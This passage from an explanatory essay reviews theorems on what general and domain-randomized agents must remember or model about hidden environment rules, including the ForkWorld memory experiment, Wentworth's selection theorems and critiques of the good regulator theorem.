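Near-optimality is also doubtful. Even with the true extrinsics vector, the A1 robot's policy failed almost a quarter of the time in simulation, and nobody knows the lowest achievable failure rate. Most of these robots also learned a single kind of task, such as walking at a given speed, while the theorem requires many goals that depend on different transitions.

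### Agents that have to remember

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when part of the environment is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended their result to such environments and to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. But the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing, and the best policy in the proof acts at random after its first choice. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know anything about the hidden world.

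The theorems about memory in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) require an agent to perform well only on average. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given sequence of actions. Suppose a hand holds either a light or a heavy block, the current observation is the same for both, and a certain push lifts the light block above a mark with probability 0.8 and the heavy one with probability 0.2. An agent whose memory is identical in the two cases must bet the same way in both. It wins half the time on average when it could win 80% of the time, a relative loss of $1-0.5/0.8=37.5\%$. An agent that loses less than that must have different memory for the two blocks.

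The memory doesn't have to contain the mass. Nayebi also proves that optimal even-odds bets don't in general reveal the probabilities, since an agent makes the same bet whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.9. Recovering the probabilities requires offering the same bet at many odds. In his framework, an agent only has to make the distinctions its tasks test in order to perform well. This may be why the memory of the Rubik's cube policy contained more information about the cube's size than about its mass.

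The setting closest to domain randomization is in Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. The rules of the environment are fixed for each episode, and the agent has to infer them from experience. Suppose that every good policy passes through a certain state, and that two environments require different actions there. Yamin and colleagues prove that the agent's memory in that state must then differ between the two environments by at least

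$$1-\eta_1-\eta_2,\qquad \eta_i=\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\Delta}.$$

The difference is the total variation distance between the probability distributions of the memory, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. $\varepsilon$ is the most reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy for the environment, $\Delta$ is the reward lost by a wrong action in that state, $\rho$ is the minimum probability of reaching the state, and $\gamma^{t_i}$ discounts for the time $t_i$ at which the agent reaches it. If $\rho$ and the discount are close to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\Delta$, the distance is at least 0.8. An ideal probe could then tell two equally likely environments apart 90% of the time.

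This matches implicit system identification much better than the internal model principle does. It concerns the policy's memory, allows large differences in physics and doesn't require exact regulation. It also agrees with the finding that policies don't store everything, because the memory need not distinguish between environments in which the same actions work.

The premise that the loss $\varepsilon$ is small is hard to satisfy, because the loss is measured against a policy that suits the environment from the start. Yamin and colleagues' experiment shows the problem. In ForkWorld, a corridor leads to a fork, the goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm, and the commands for up and down are swapped in one of the two environments. The corridor gives no clue about which environment the agent is in. When the agent first reaches the fork, its memory can't differ between the environments,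 so the theorem implies that no agent can have a small enough loss there.

The results still fit the general idea. A memoryless agent reached the goal in 19% of trials, while agents with memory reached it in 75–88%. Linear probes identified the environment no better than chance on the first visit to the fork, but with 97–100% accuracy on later visits for agents with memory. Yamin and colleagues report no untrained network for comparison, and one of the agents received its recent positions and commands directly as input, which makes the swap easy to decode. For robots, the theorem is most relevant when evidence comes before the decision that depends on it, as when a walking robot carries a load for several strides before reaching a stair.

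Yamin and colleagues also prove that the rules of the environment can be decoded from memory, but they make the much stronger assumption that the memory is good enough to predict the value of many extra goals. Predicting each value amounts to answering a question about the next state, so this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues | Yamin and colleagues | Typical domain-randomized policy |
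|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | any variable in the environment | goals | hidden rules and goals | a chosen list of physical parameters |
| What the agent observes | part of the environment, plus the change | everything | everything except the rules | noisy sensor readings |
| Required performance | near-optimal after every change | bounded failure rate on every goal | near-optimal in every environment | none guaranteed, trained for average reward |
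| Location of the information | policies across changes | policies across goals | memory | memory, according to probes |

### Selection theorems and their critics

John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, has proposed a research programme for results of this kind, which he calls *selection theorems*. They describe what sort of agent a selection process, such as evolution, market competition or the training of a neural network, will favour across a broad class of environments. In this framework, domain randomization is a selection process, and the question is whether it favours policies that represent the physics of their environment.

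The most relevant example in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* is the "Gooder Regulator" theorem. In this theorem, a system stores a summary of the information it receives and later uses that summary and new information to choose an action. If selection favours good results and small summaries, and the new information can change the task in enough ways, the best summary is equivalent to the Bayesian belief about the hidden state.

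That is stronger than the earlier argument that a belief is *sufficient* for optimal action, but training a robot policy usually meets neither condition. A policy trained on one fixed reward needs much less than the whole belief, and ordinary training doesn't penalize it for storing more than it needs. These arguments also assume that selection can find the better strategies, but training on reward alone failed to find them in the oracle bandit.

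*The Internal Model Principle* asks whether that principle is also a selection theorem. By itself it isn't, because it describes controllers that regulate exactly but doesn't show that any process favours them. The principle would amount to a selection theorem if combined with an engineer who rejects every design with a lasting error, but training on average reward is a weaker filter.

Critics of this line of work often begin with its best-known ancestor, the "good regulator" theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that a certain kind of optimal regulator follows a deterministic policy. Such a policy could give the same command in every state, so it need not be a model in any ordinary sense. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend another version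 of the idea in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, but they also note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* raises the further objection that theorems of this type describe how an agent behaves and reveal nothing about its internal structure. This objection also applies to the newer results on world models. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would "contain" a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because an observer could calculate the model from the table. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. The objection applies less to the internal model principle because its conclusion is about the dynamics inside the control loop.

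Richens and colleagues also question the usual remedy, which is to edit a network's internal representation and check that its behaviour changes accordingly. They argue that expecting sensible behaviour after such an edit already presupposes a causal model, so the reasoning may be circular. This is less of a problem for the memory swap between a lightly and a heavily loaded robot, because if the swap changed nothing, that would count against the claim that the policy uses a stored estimate.
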